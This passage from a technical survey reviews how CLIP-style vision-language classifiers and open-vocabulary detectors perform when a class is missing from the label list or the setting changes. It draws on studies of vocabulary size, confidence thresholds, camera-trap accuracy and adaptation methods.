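OpenAI also tested CLIP with a list that had no suitable label for some of the pictures (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating CLIP*). The researchers gave CLIP 10,000 photographs of faces and 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, and the other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The researchers wanted to see whose faces would get the insulting labels. CLIP gave them most often to young people's faces,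 so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again.

| Age of the person | Given an animal or crime label | Same, with "child" on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The race and gender labels were for men and women, so a toddler probably matched none of them well. Adding the class "child" removed most of the insulting labels for small children and about half of them for teenagers. It barely changed the results for adults, who already had suitable labels, so a missing class can't explain the insulting labels they received. CLIP also gave animal labels to about 14% of the photographs of Black people, compared with less than 8% for every other group.

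In a third test, CLIP had to name celebrities in photographs. It identified 59.2% of them when choosing from 100 names, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000. Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether they used the same photographs with each list, so the first drop could be partly because the photographs used with the 1,000-name list showed less famous people.

### What happens as the vocabulary grows

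A longer class list usually comes with more kinds of picture, which makes it hard to tell which of the two lowers accuracy. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five, such as insects or flowers. They started with one group's names and pictures, then added the other groups one at a time. In one version they added each new group's names and pictures. In the other they added only the names, so every new name was wrong for every picture.

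A version of CLIP using the RN101 image encoder averaged 68.3% accuracy with five class names. Adding both names and pictures lowered its average to 55.4% across the different list lengths, and adding only names lowered it to 54.9%. These results are so close that competition between names probably accounts for nearly all of the loss. Both figures average over short and long lists, so the loss at the full 100 names must have been larger. A stronger version of CLIP lost about 7 or 8 points on the same tests, and losses on groups of ImageNet classes were mostly around 3 points.

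The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Another version of CLIP identified 81.2% of insect pictures when choosing among the five insect names, but only 57.0% when the list also included all the other groups. As the list grew, accuracy fell by about 21 points on average for medium-sized mammals but only about half a point for flowers, so a user who tested a longer list on flowers would conclude that list length hardly matters.

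Ren and colleagues attribute this to small margins. The cosine similarity between a picture and its own class name exceeded the similarity to the closest wrong name by a median of 0.005. After CLIP's scaling factor of 100, that makes the right name's softmax score only about 1.65 times that of the closest wrong name. A new name can therefore change the answer with a similarity only slightly higher than that wrong name's. The researchers think the main weakness is that the text embeddings of different class names are too close together.

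They also searched a large dictionary for the three names that would most reduce accuracy when added to a ten-class list. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" (the horse family) lowered CLIP's accuracy by 52.7 percentage points. This is a worst case, since nobody would add these names by accident. It also slightly overstates CLIP's errors, because the pictures were tiny bitmaps and some showed horses, so some of the answers counted as wrong were true.

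### Testing each picture with and without its class

The right name was always available in Ren and colleagues' tests, but Miller and colleagues also tested classifiers without it. They used the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet and tested each one twice. In the first test, the list held all 1,000 class names, and the researchers recorded which pictures the classifier got right. In the second, they deleted the picture's own class and left the other 999. This made every answer wrong, so each classifier made exactly 50,000 open-set errors. The experiment measures whether a rejection score can separate those errors from the correct answers in the first test.

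This design uses the same photographs on both sides of the comparison, so a score can't do well by detecting differences in lighting or camera. Wang, Vaze and Han found this problem in older benchmarks, where new classes often came with a new style of picture.

The six classifiers were CLIP, ALIGN, CoCa, ImageBind, SigLIP and LanguageBind, all from 2021 to 2023. Miller and colleagues report two operating points for each: precision at 95% recall, for users who want to lose few correct answers, and recall at 95% precision, for users who will tolerate only one open-set error in every 20 accepted answers. Recall is the share of correct answers that the threshold lets through, and the precision figures count only correct answers and open-set errors. The table uses the top softmax score, or for SigLIP the largest of its separate class scores.

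| Classifier | Accuracy, full list | AUROC | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 0.80 | 46.2% | 3.4% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 0.81 | 48.1% | 8.3% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 0.79 | 46.0% | 3.4% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 0.83 | 52.8% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 0.81 | 52.1% | 2.2% or 5.2% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 0.84 | 54.7% | 10.5% |

Miller and colleagues give two different figures for SigLIP's recall. An alternative score based on entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax scores are spread over the list, raised the best results to 58.4% precision and 11.1% recall.

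CLIP classified 31,023 pictures correctly with the full class list. A threshold that keeps 95% of those correct answers (about 29,500) also accepts about 34,300 of the 50,000 open-set errors. Rejection at that threshold raises precision by only 8 points, from 38% to 46%. With a much stricter threshold, CLIP keeps only about 1,050 of its correct answers, so a user who needed that level of reliability would have to send nearly everything to a person.

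The previous section suggested that similarities before the softmax might show whether any class fits. In this experiment, the largest raw similarity did worse than the softmax score for all five classifiers that produce raw similarities. CLIP's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.72, and at 95% precision its recall was 0.1%. Some pictures probably match almost any text better than others do, which would make a fixed cut-off on raw similarity unreliable. The softmax score cancels that out by comparing names with each other. With 999 names left, a picture without its own class may also match several of them about equally well, which would lower its softmax score. That advantage could shrink with a list as short as dog, cat and rabbit, but Miller and colleagues didn't test lists that short.

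Some of the open-set errors may have been reasonable answers. Suppose a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a keyboard. Once "desk" is removed from the class list, "keyboard" is a fair description but still counts as an error. Li and colleagues found ImageNet pictures for which people accepted several labels, so this must sometimes happen. ImageNet also contains many breeds of dog, so deleting one breed leaves many similar ones. This makes the test harder, and a user whose classes are less alike might get better results.

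### Object detectors

Miller and colleagues ran a similar test on seven object detectors: CORA, Detic, OVR-CNN, OV-DETR, RegionCLIP, ViLD and VLDet. A detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names each one, using class names that the user supplies. They used the COCO test set, which has 4,952 pictures and 80 classes of everyday objects. For the second test, they removed the names of all the labelled objects in the picture from the class list, so any box the detector drew was an open-set error.

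The detectors produced between about 113,000 and 1.5 million such boxes, or roughly 20 to 300 per picture. The largest totals probably just reflect the software's limit on boxes per picture, since 1,485,600 is exactly 300 for each of the 4,952 pictures, and 495,200, another reported total, is exactly 100 for each. The researchers applied no minimum score, so many of these boxes would have been very weak detections that no user would see.

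Precision at 95% recall, which takes the scores into account, was still poor, between 5.9% and 21.9%. The detectors did better at stricter score thresholds, where the best kept 48.5% of its correct boxes at 95% precision. The classifiers were often very confident about unlisted objects, while the detectors tended to give low scores to objects they had identified correctly. All but one of the detectors already had a "background" option meant for objects that weren't on the list.

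AUROC can be misleading here. ViLD had a high AUROC of 0.97, but its precision at 95% recall was 7.5%. Although it accepts only about 13% of its open-set boxes at that threshold, it draws 300 boxes for every picture, which leaves about 38 wrong boxes in each.

### Random words and longer lists

Miller and colleagues then gave the models a way to answer "none of these". They added random words of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", to the class list. If a picture matches one of these negative words better than any real class name, the model rejects it. The results with 2,500 random words were as follows.

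| Classifier | Open-set errors left, out of 50,000 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35,092 | 62.1% | 57.3% |
| ALIGN | 37,738 | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| CoCa | 34,360 | 63.4% | 58.2% |
| ImageBind | 22,872 | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| SigLIP | 26,110 | 75.7% | 69.0% |
| LanguageBind | 21,230 | 78.5% | 69.1% |

ImageBind's open-set errors fell by more than half, but its accuracy dropped by 8.4 points. Most of the benefit came from the first 500 words, which removed about 20,800 errors and lost about 2,500 correct answers. The next 2,000 words removed only 6,300 more errors and lost another 1,700 correct answers.

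For CLIP, random words worked less well than a threshold. With 2,500 of them, CLIP kept 28,657 correct answers and 35,092 errors, while the plain threshold described earlier kept about 29,500 correct answers and 34,300 errors. Miller and colleagues found that the words mostly removed low-confidence errors, many of which a threshold would catch anyway. With ImageBind, the words also removed high-confidence errors, which a threshold would miss.

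Adding random embeddings directly, instead of words, did almost nothing for CoCa and LanguageBind, but it cut SigLIP's open-set errors to 2,258 and its accuracy to 21.1%. The effects on detectors were just as inconsistent. Adding 100 random words raised OV-DETR's precision at 95% recall from 5.9% to 27.0%, with a small loss of accuracy, but lowered ViLD's from 7.5% to 2.7%. With 100 random embeddings, Detic had a perfect rejection result because it made no open-set errors, but the number of objects it found correctly fell from 14,670 to 371.

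That result also shows how recall can mislead. Recall here is calculated only over the correct answers that remain, so a method can raise its score by first discarding most of its correct answers. A comparison of negative words with a threshold should therefore include the raw counts as well.

Some random strings caught far more errors than others, so it makes sense to choose negative words more carefully, as later methods do. *QueryAdapter* (2025), for example, uses the most common object names from captions of its training data.

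Another approach is to list so many real names that nothing is left out. Miller and colleagues lengthened the ImageNet list with related nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, and both accuracy and the separation of open-set errors got worse. They conclude that listing a whole vocabulary may not be feasible. The drop in accuracy agrees with Ren and colleagues' findings. But Miller and colleagues deliberately chose nouns that were not close relatives of the existing classes, so the new names were never meant to be the right answer, which is the main reason to lengthen a list. A user who adds "fox" because foxes keep turning up also adds competition among the names, but gets correct answers for the foxes. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

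### How common the unlisted pictures were

Miller and colleagues' precision figures depend on how many unlisted pictures were in the test. Each classifier was given 50,000 of them, while the number of correct answers on listed pictures ranged from 31,023 to 39,243. Few real cameras would have an unlisted object in half of their pictures, so the finding that about half of the accepted answers are open-set errors doesn't apply to most uses.

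The share of open-set errors that a threshold lets through doesn't depend on the mix of listed and unlisted pictures. Calculated from the published precision, this share is 69% for CLIP and between 62% and 71% for the six classifiers. It is close to FPR95, but with the threshold set on correctly classified pictures only. The next table applies CLIP's rates to 1,000 pictures with different numbers of unlisted ones, assuming that the unlisted pictures score as they did in the experiment.

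| Unlisted pictures per 1,000 | Right answers accepted | Listed pictures accepted with a wrong label | Unlisted pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 584 | 268 | 7 |
| 100 | 531 | 244 | 69 |
| 500 | 295 | 136 | 343 |

When one picture in 10 belongs to no listed class, open-set errors make up about 8% of the accepted answers, and ordinary mix-ups between listed classes are more than three times as common. Miller and colleagues' precision measure leaves out these mix-ups because it compares open-set errors only with correct answers. CLIP makes many mix-ups here because it has to choose among 1,000 names. With an easier list, it would make fewer, and open-set errors would be a larger share of all errors.

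The imbalance also affects their conclusion that the scores were worse at catching open-set errors than ordinary mix-ups. CLIP's precision at 95% recall was 46.2% against open-set errors and 68.5% against mix-ups. But if CLIP had made as many open-set errors as mix-ups (18,977), its precision against open-set errors would have been about 69%, roughly the same as against mix-ups. The AUROC values, which don't depend on how many errors of each kind there are, were almost the same for both kinds in most of the models. Miller and colleagues suspect that more of the open-set errors have very high confidence, which could still matter at strict thresholds.

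The same arithmetic decides whether random words are worth using. Suppose ImageBind with 2,500 of them receives 1,000 pictures, 100 of which are unlisted. The words would prevent about 54 open-set errors and discard about 76 right answers. Under Chow's rule, where an error costs 1, that is worthwhile if a refusal costs less than about 0.42. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures are unlisted, a refusal would have to cost less than about 0.06. (These limits would be somewhat higher if they counted the mix-ups that the words also catch.)

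The experiment is good evidence that these models can't reliably tell when a class is missing from the list, but it doesn't show much about how often that will cause an error in a particular place. It also didn't test pictures that look unfamiliar, because every picture whose class was left off the list came from the same collection as the others.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the two-part ImageNet test on models from 2025 or 2026. Miller and colleagues also used one of the smaller versions of CLIP. In their results, more accurate classifiers tended to separate open-set errors better, so newer models may well do better too, but that is a guess.

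In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in 37 vision-language models released between 2021 and 2025. They collected pictures of 560 unusual concepts and checked whether each picture's similarity to its own description exceeded a threshold set separately for each model. On the full set, the average pass rate was 61.6% for models released in 2021, 73.6% for 2022, 62.9% for 2023, 74.6% for 2024 and 72.5% for 2025. The average improved more on a harder subset, from 22.8% for 2021 to 52.4% for 2025, but Luo and colleagues built that subset from pictures that an OpenAI CLIP model matched poorly, which probably makes the early models look worse than they were. Better recognition would help a user who lists the right name, but the study doesn't test what happens when that name is missing.

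*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system whose training includes cases where the named object is missing. The system takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a picture. A separate part of the model, the presence token, estimates the probability that the named object is in the picture at all. The program multiplies this probability by each candidate object's score, so a candidate with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.09 if the presence score is 0.1. The training data also included hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are absent but easy to confuse with what is there. CLIP's training had no cases with a missing answer, because the right text was always in the batch. Carion and colleagues found that the presence token and the hard negatives both improved results. The approach is promising, but the improvement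 is in finding named objects, which is a different task from rejecting a picture whose class is missing from a list.

The closest recent experiment on class lists is *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers imagined a rescue team using a drone to look for a missing person in a forest. The team might list only "person", or add "clothes", "hat", "shoes", "gloves" and "bag", since lost belongings are useful clues. The researchers tested four detectors, each as released and again after tuning on forest pictures. The 4,400 forest pictures used for the test had no people in them, but nearly all showed belongings that the researchers had placed there. The researchers counted every box labelled "person" with a score of at least 0.25.

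| Detector | False "person" boxes, "person" only | Same, with belongings listed |
|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO, untuned | 3,977 | 1,467 |
| GroundingDINO, tuned | 5,172 | 301 |
| GLIP, untuned | 89,942 | 91,457 |
| GLIP, tuned | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo, untuned | 3,686 | 2,642 |
| OmDet-Turbo, tuned | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2, untuned | 0 | 0 |
| OWLv2, tuned | 216 | 216 |

With only "person" on the list, about three quarters of untuned GroundingDINO's false alarms were on belongings. It seems to have labelled a jacket on the ground "person" because the list had no better name, just as the fox was labelled "dog". Kim and colleagues rightly treat this as a hypothesis, because listing the belongings removed about 25,000 false alarms from tuned GLIP, but only about 4,000 of those were on belongings. GLIP, GroundingDINO and OmDet-Turbo all combine the listed names with the picture before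 scoring any boxes, so an extra name can change every score. OWLv2 scores each name separately, and its "person" boxes didn't change with the list. Its perfect result without tuning mostly reflects low scores, since at a threshold of 0.5 it found none of the real people either.

Tuning GroundingDINO with only the long list made its false alarms rarer with that list and more common with the short one. A team that tested the tuned detector with the long list and then searched for "person" alone would get about 17 times as many false alarms as it expected. The wording of a list can matter as much as its length. Replacing "person" with "hiker" cut untuned GLIP's accuracy score for people from 56.8 to 22.2, and *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) found similarly large drops when users named a broader category than the one they wanted.

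Listing the things most likely to cause confusion worked much better here than listing random words did in Miller and colleagues' tests, at least for the tuned detectors. But the team has to know what those things are, which is easier for a forest search than for a place nobody has studied. The longer list can also make a detector miss people it found with the short list. At a threshold of 0.25, tuned GroundingDINO lost at most 0.8% of those people, which seems a small loss for so many fewer false alarms. Untuned OmDet-Turbo, at a threshold of 0.5, lost up to 36%.

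## Experiments in unfamiliar settings with familiar classes

A user can also keep the same classes but move the camera. The pictures then look different, and accuracy usually falls. The clearest measurements of this drop come from camera traps, which are wildlife cameras that stay in one place and take a picture when something warm or moving passes.

### Wildlife cameras at new locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a fixed-class classifier on 13,553 pictures from 10 cameras. They tested it on pictures the same cameras took on other days, and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. All the cameras were in the American Southwest, and the 15 classes, such as "coyote" and "bird", stayed the same.

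| What the classifier saw | Accuracy at familiar cameras | Accuracy at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Only the animal, cropped out | 91.9% | 80.4% |

With whole pictures, the error rate rose from about 19% at familiar cameras to 41% at new ones. The overall mix of animals was similar at both, so label shift probably doesn't explain the increase.

The likely cause is that the classifier had partly learned to recognise places. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, and each camera in the study had its own mix of animals. If 80% of one camera's pictures show rabbits, a classifier can label them all "rabbit" just by recognising a rock in the corner, and be right 80% of the time. Training reinforces this shortcut just as it reinforces learning what a rabbit looks like. The shortcut fails at a new site, where the rock is gone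 or a similar rock stands where coyotes pass. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes the same problem with vegetation and lighting.

Cropping the images to the animal removes most of the background, and it halved the loss in accuracy from 22 percentage points to 11. But errors still more than doubled in unfamiliar settings, from 8.1% to 19.6%. A crop keeps some background around the animal, along with all the effects of the camera itself. Some of these cameras used infrared light at night and others a white flash, and their angle and distance to the animals also varied.

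Other studies of fixed-class systems found losses of a similar size. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a study of Canadian park cameras in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

A multi-use classifier that never trained on a particular camera's pictures can't have memorised their background, so it might work better there than one that did. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model trained on biological data, at 546 cameras from 17 collections. The model was given a list of the species known to occur at each camera, so every species pictured was on the list. Accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was only 50–80% at another 162, so a new camera would have roughly a three in ten chance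 of either result.

Accuracy can also change at a single site as the vegetation grows, the light changes and animals migrate. At 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model on all the labelled pictures so far and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. Average accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 75.8% without retraining. Seasonal change was only part of the cause. Even when they trained on pictures from every period at a site, ordinary retraining did worse than no retraining at 214 of the 546 cameras. The two most common species made up about 71% of the pictures at an average camera, which left few examples of the rest.

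A more careful training method, which changed only a small part of the model and corrected for the imbalance between species, reached 82.2% on the next period. The same method reached 90.4% when trained on pictures from all periods. The 8-point difference is a rough upper limit on how much the seasons lowered the score, because the second version also had more pictures to learn from.

### Background and other causes

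CLIP may not know a particular rock, but its training pictures came from the internet, where ducks are usually near water. The Waterbirds test shows the effect of this by placing birds on land or water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports how often CLIP got the type of bird right:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
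| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Moving waterbirds onto land raised CLIP's errors from about 12% to 30%, although the birds were the same.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports a larger test, on 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model put objects into 20 kinds of background, from beaches to kitchens, and CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet names. Accuracy fell by 24 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others, so a test on a few classes could easily mislead. The editing may also have altered some of the objects, which would exaggerate the effect of the background.

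The same researchers found that background caused few of CLIP's errors on unedited photographs. They masked parts of each picture to find the region that CLIP's answer depended on, and checked whether it was mostly object or background. Background accounted for about 9% of the errors on ImageNet, while confusion between similar-looking classes accounted for 47%. These results are compatible with the large drop on edited pictures, because the background in an ordinary photograph is usually the expected one, so relying on it tends to help.

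Background may not be to blame for every loss of accuracy in a new setting. CounterAnimals is a collection of animal photographs with an easier group, which has common backgrounds, and a harder group, which has unusual ones. CLIP got 32% of the easier group and 47% of the harder group wrong, but by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi's measure, background caused only 6–7% of the errors in either group. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by isolating the animals from their surroundings. The gap between the groups was still around 10 points for one CLIP model and 6 for another.

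Poor picture quality also lowers accuracy. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram et al., 2026) compared models' accuracy on clear photographs and wildlife-camera pictures, using the same list of 96 species for both. BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2, fell from 89% to 71%. Qwen3-VL 8B, a multimodal chat model small enough to run near the camera, fell from 56.5% to 34.2%. The researchers attribute the drops to blur, poor light and animals only partly in the frame, because accuracy also fell when a model only had to name the genus or family.

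They also suggest that the specialist, BioCLIP, and the chat model, Qwen3-VL, suffered about equally, since their losses of 18 and 22 points are statistically indistinguishable. As a share of each model's correct answers, however, the losses differ more, at about a fifth for BioCLIP and about two fifths for Qwen3-VL.

### Whether broad training data solves the problem

In early tests on sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar kinds of picture, CLIP was far more accurate than ImageNet-trained models that matched it on ordinary photographs. This raised hopes that training on hundreds of millions of varied pictures had enabled it to recognize objects such as dogs in any style or surroundings.

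Within months, Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, gave a less hopeful explanation in *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car* (2021). CLIP's training objective pulls each picture's embedding towards the embedding of its caption. If people write "I took a picture of my dog" wherever the dog is sitting, training pulls all those pictures towards the same point, and the model learns to ignore the dog's position. Gal calls this a soft invariance because it comes from the data and holds only for the kinds of variation the data contain.

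The same process can teach the model to ignore things that matter. Gal imagines dashcam pictures captioned "a black car in front of me". Some show a red traffic light and others a green one, but the captions don't mention it, so training gives the red and green pictures similar embeddings. Gal reports, without giving figures, that CLIP did very badly at telling red lights from green, and concedes that the example is simplified because some captions are more detailed. If the argument is right, it makes rejection harder too. A user can add "red traffic light" and "green traffic light" to the class list, but no list or threshold can recover information that the embedding has lost.

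Later experiments supported Gal's emphasis on data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the other plausible explanations for CLIP's robustness, which were the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective. All three mattered little compared with which pictures were in the training set.

That left open whether CLIP had learned something general from its varied training pictures or had just seen pictures like the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures and retrained the model. Performance hardly changed, which suggests that CLIP had learned something general.

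In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier filtering had removed near-copies but left other images in the same style. At least 6.4% of the filtered training set still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar renditions. They labelled 19,000 pictures by hand, used most of them to train a program that separates photographs from renditions, and built a training set of 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained only on those photographs did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training creates only "the illusion" of coping with new kinds of picture.

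The experiments in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* suggest that "illusion" is a little strong. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of pictures and tested them on sketches.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
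| The same, plus sketches of other classes on the list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not on the list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Varied training alone closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last, even though the model had never seen a sketch. But it didn't help with every style, and the models still failed on quick doodles.

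In the third row, adding sketches of some listed classes unexpectedly made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learned the shortcut of assigning every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched in training. Sketches of unlisted classes didn't encourage this shortcut, and adding them helped. Similarly, if a farmer tunes a classifier on night pictures that show only cows, it could label every animal photographed at night as a cow.

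Newer models seem to handle unfamiliar settings better. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found SigLIP 2 more robust than CLIP in nearly all of its tests on difficult pictures. A version of CLIP designed for robustness got only 34% right on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers had misclassified. The study suggests that more varied training data may explain SigLIP 2's advantage, but it didn't test that. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP were less affected by misleading visual cues.

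Gal's view still seems mostly right, though varied training data also helps somewhat with styles it doesn't include. His view also makes many published results hard to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out that models trained on web-scale data have probably seen most of the kinds of picture in the standard tests, so good results there may not carry over to settings whose pictures are rare online. CLIP's trouble with MNIST's handwritten digits was an early example.

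### Whether confidence still works

A confidence threshold could catch the extra errors a classifier makes in unfamiliar settings if the classifier were less confident when it was wrong. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this for CLIP on ImageNet and four variants with the same kinds of class. Every picture belonged to a listed class, so AUROC here is the chance that a right answer has a higher softmax score than a wrong one. The fourth column gives the share of wrong answers that pass a threshold set to keep 95% of the right ones. The last column is calculated from the others.

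| Pictures | Accuracy | AUROC | Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 0.81 | 73% | 28% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 61.2% | 0.80 | 72% | 32% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 74.2% | 0.88 | 60% | 18% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 45.7% | 0.81 | 71% | 47% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled earlier models) | 50.1% | 0.77 | 77% | 45% |

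(ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which makes them easier in that respect.)

Confidence ranks answers about as well on sketches as on ordinary photographs, which helps a rejection rule but isn't enough. The classifier makes more mistakes on sketches, and the threshold lets through the same share of them as on photographs, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. To bring that share back to the original 28%, a user would have to raise the threshold and reject many more right answers.

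The results in the table are also optimistic because they assume a new threshold for each collection. Finding the score that keeps 95% of right answers requires labelled pictures from the new setting. A threshold carried over from ordinary photographs could keep far more or far fewer of the right answers.

Misleading backgrounds can also make confidence unreliable. On Waterbirds, Dong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.77, and 84% of the wrong answers passed the threshold. They used a second vision model to compare each picture with 16 labelled examples of the class that CLIP had chosen. Across the five ImageNet collections, this cut the average share of wrong answers that passed from 70% to 63%. However, the user has to find labelled pictures for every class, which is less convenient than just typing in a name.

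The softmax score was better at spotting wrong answers than the largest raw similarity, with an average AUROC of 0.81 against 0.67 on the five collections. It also did better than other scores developed for spotting unlisted inputs.

Confidence is less useful for predicting a classifier's accuracy across a whole site. Jeon and colleagues compared BioCLIP 2's average softmax score at each camera with its accuracy there and found only a moderate correlation, with many exceptions. They also tried using confidence to decide when a model needed retraining, which worked about as well as guessing.

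### A new look or a new class

A user can't tell from a low score whether the setting or the class is unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier with no fox class gives "dog" a score of 0.95 for a dog in daylight, 0.70 for a dog at night, and 0.84 for a fox in daylight. A threshold of 0.9 rejects both the fox and the dog at night, and a threshold of 0.6 accepts both. No threshold can accept the dog at night and reject the fox, because the fox has the higher score.

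To have the dog recognized, the owner needs a better lamp or a model trained on more pictures of animals in the dark. The fox was rejected because the classifier has no class for it, so the owner needs to add one. If the rejection rate doubles after a camera moves, somebody has to look at the rejected pictures to tell which problem caused the increase.

Experiments can have the same problem when they change the setting and the species together. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained an add-on for CLIP on African wildlife pictures, where it reached 84.8% accuracy, and then tested it on American ones, where it reached 16.2%. They attributed the drop partly to differences in background and lighting. But the species also differed, so the 69-point drop doesn't show how much accuracy would fall in a new setting with the same species. Beery and colleagues avoided this problem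 by staying in one region, and Jeon and colleagues by listing only the species at each camera. Those choices make their results easier to interpret, but neither experiment tests what happens when a new species appears.

### Using unlabelled pictures from the new setting

Open-set domain adaptation tries to handle both changes together. The user collects unlabelled pictures from the new setting, knowing that only some belong to listed classes. A program then uses the whole batch to adjust the classifier, the threshold or both. Older methods also need labelled pictures from the original setting, or a model trained on them. A multi-use classifier can use the class names instead.

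The usual approach is to retrain the model so that pictures suspected of belonging to no listed class move away from the listed classes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Retraining*, argue that this can damage the model, because many unlisted things resemble a listed one. In one of their tests, the model matched nearly all the pictures of keyboards, an unlisted class, to "computer". CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN each matched about half of the unlisted classes, on average, to a single listed class in this way.

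Their method, VLM-OpenXpert, leaves the model as it is and works in four steps:

1. The program classifies every picture in the batch and computes the entropy of its softmax scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the list.
2. It reshapes the entropy values to make them less lopsided, fits two bell curves to them, and puts the threshold halfway between the centres of the curves. The low-entropy curve should hold the listed pictures and the high-entropy curve the unlisted ones.
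3. It takes the pictures that are most clearly on the unlisted side and finds the main directions in which their embeddings lie. It then subtracts part of that component from every picture's embedding.
4. It computes the entropy again, fits a new threshold and rejects the pictures above it. The others keep their original class.

The results are given as HOS, the harmonic mean of accuracy on listed classes and the share of unlisted pictures rejected. A system that gets 90% on one and 50% on the other scores 64%, so a high score requires doing well on both. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and product photographs, and VisDA tests the move from computer-generated pictures to real ones. All the methods below use one of two versions of CLIP.

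| Method | CLIP version | What it needs besides class names and unlabelled new pictures | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSMDA | B/32 | Labelled pictures from the old setting; retraining | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| UniOT | B/16 | Labelled pictures from the old setting; retraining | 80.3% | not given |
| COCA | B/16 | A model trained on the old setting; retraining | 79.8% | 86.3% |
| UOTA | B/32 | Retraining | 80.4% | 85.3% |
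| VLM-OpenXpert | B/32 | Nothing | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| VLM-OpenXpert | B/16 | Nothing | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The method with the fewest requirements does about as well as the others or better, and it adds only 2.5% to the running time. Much of the benefit comes from the threshold. The best threshold differed a lot between collections, and replacing a fixed threshold (half the maximum score) with a fitted one raised HOS from 66.9% to 76.4% for CLIP and from 52.1% to 80.0% for SigLIP. Adding the subtraction step raised these to 80.5% and 81.4%. On six more varied collections, a larger CLIP model with the full method reached only 65.4%.

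This result is encouraging for anyone who can collect a batch of pictures before relying on the program's answers. It also fits the suggestion from learning theory that unlabelled inputs could supply information that listed examples can't. But the method assumes that one hump in the scores comes from listed pictures and the other from unlisted ones. At a camera with few new species and many dark pictures, the second hump could come mostly from familiar animals at night, and the program would reject them.

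The halfway threshold also doesn't depend on how common unlisted pictures are, and neither do HOS, FPR95 or AUROC. Suppose the two curves have the same width and their centres are three standard deviations apart. The threshold then rejects 93% of unlisted pictures and accepts 93% of listed ones. If only 10 of 1,000 pictures are unlisted, the program rejects about 9 of them and about 66 pictures of listed classes, so about seven in eight rejections are mistakes.

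## How rejection scores work and how they do on benchmarks

A threshold can separate pictures that belong to a listed class from pictures that don't only if the two groups get different scores. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the score. Some use only the similarities between a picture and the listed names, which a multi-use classifier already computes. Others also compare the picture with words outside the list, or with negated versions of the listed names.

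### Scores from the listed names alone

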